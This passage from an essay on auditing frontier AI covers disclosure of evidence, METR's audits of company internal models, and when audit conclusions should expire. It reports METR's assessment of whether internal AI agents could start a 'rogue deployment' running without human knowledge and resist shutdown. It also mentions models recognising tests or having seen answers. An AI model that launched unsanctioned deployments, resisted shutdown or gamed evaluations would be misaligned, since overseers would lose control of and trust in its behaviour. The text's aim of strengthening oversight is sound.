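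Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can disagree with their judgement and notice if an evaluator is too friendly. This matters more where there are no agreed criteria. Most readers can form their own view of a report that a program selects women at 0.85 times the men's rate. But if an auditor reports that risk is "low" and withholds the reasons, readers have to rely on how much they trust the auditor. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk, but it is fair to expect auditors to at least list what they have left out.

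METR has also assessed companies instead of models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

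This question suits internal models because it doesn't depend on a release date or a list of uses. But the terms were generous to the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Future audits could fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start. METR stands by its findings, but it also admits that it sometimes refrained from unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships.

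### When a conclusion expires

An audit of a general-purpose model can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, called validity conditions, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with new reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

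METR's reviews already contain some conditions. Its conclusion about the February report applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so it does not cover the later Claude Mythos Preview. METR also committed to publishing a new review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that affected METR's opinion.

However, "less capable" can be hard to apply. Anthropic judged Model 2 to be better than its Mythos 5 model in some areas and worse in others. If an audit had covered "Mythos 5 and anything less capable", the company could have argued either that it covered Model 2 or that it didn't. A better condition would name the abilities that matter to the audit's conclusion and the score on each that would require reviewing that conclusion.

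Arguments from limited ability go out of date soonest. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* points out that they become harder to sustain as models improve. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made such an argument, based mainly on the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which means it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long.

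Suppose an auditor decides that a horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. That is 15 times the current horizon, or about 3.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours in nearly 16 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it will take less than eight. The auditor should set the review date well before then, because the test could underestimate the model and a new model might bring a sudden improvement.

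Other changes can undermine a conclusion even if the model stays the same. The table suggests which changes should reopen an audit and how much of the audit each should reopen.

| Change | What the auditor should examine again |
|---|---|
| A more capable model, released or internal | Every claim that relies on limited ability |
| New tools or permissions for an existing model | What the model could now do, and whether the monitoring covers it |
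| Weaker or different safeguards | Every claim that relies on those safeguards |
| A serious incident or a near miss | The claim that the incident contradicts, and why the audit missed the problem |
| Evidence that the model recognises a test or has seen its answers | Every conclusion that relies on that test |
| A new version of the developer's safety framework | Whether the old criteria still apply, and what the developer dropped |

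The same list matters to people who build on the model. If the supplier of the hospital's assistant switches to a new version of the underlying model, the 93.1% result no longer describes what patients get. The hospital's auditor should test the urgent messages again but does not need to recheck whether each shift has a named nurse.

A change to a model should reopen only the claims it affects, rather than the whole audit. Developers adjust their models constantly, and one that faced a full audit for each adjustment might put off fixing a safety fault. Recording which evidence supports each claim lets the auditor tell which claims a change affects. The developer should have to report these changes to the auditor, since outsiders may be unable to tell that an internal model has gained a new permission. Each conclusion should also have a fixed expiry date, in case the developer doesn't report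 a change.
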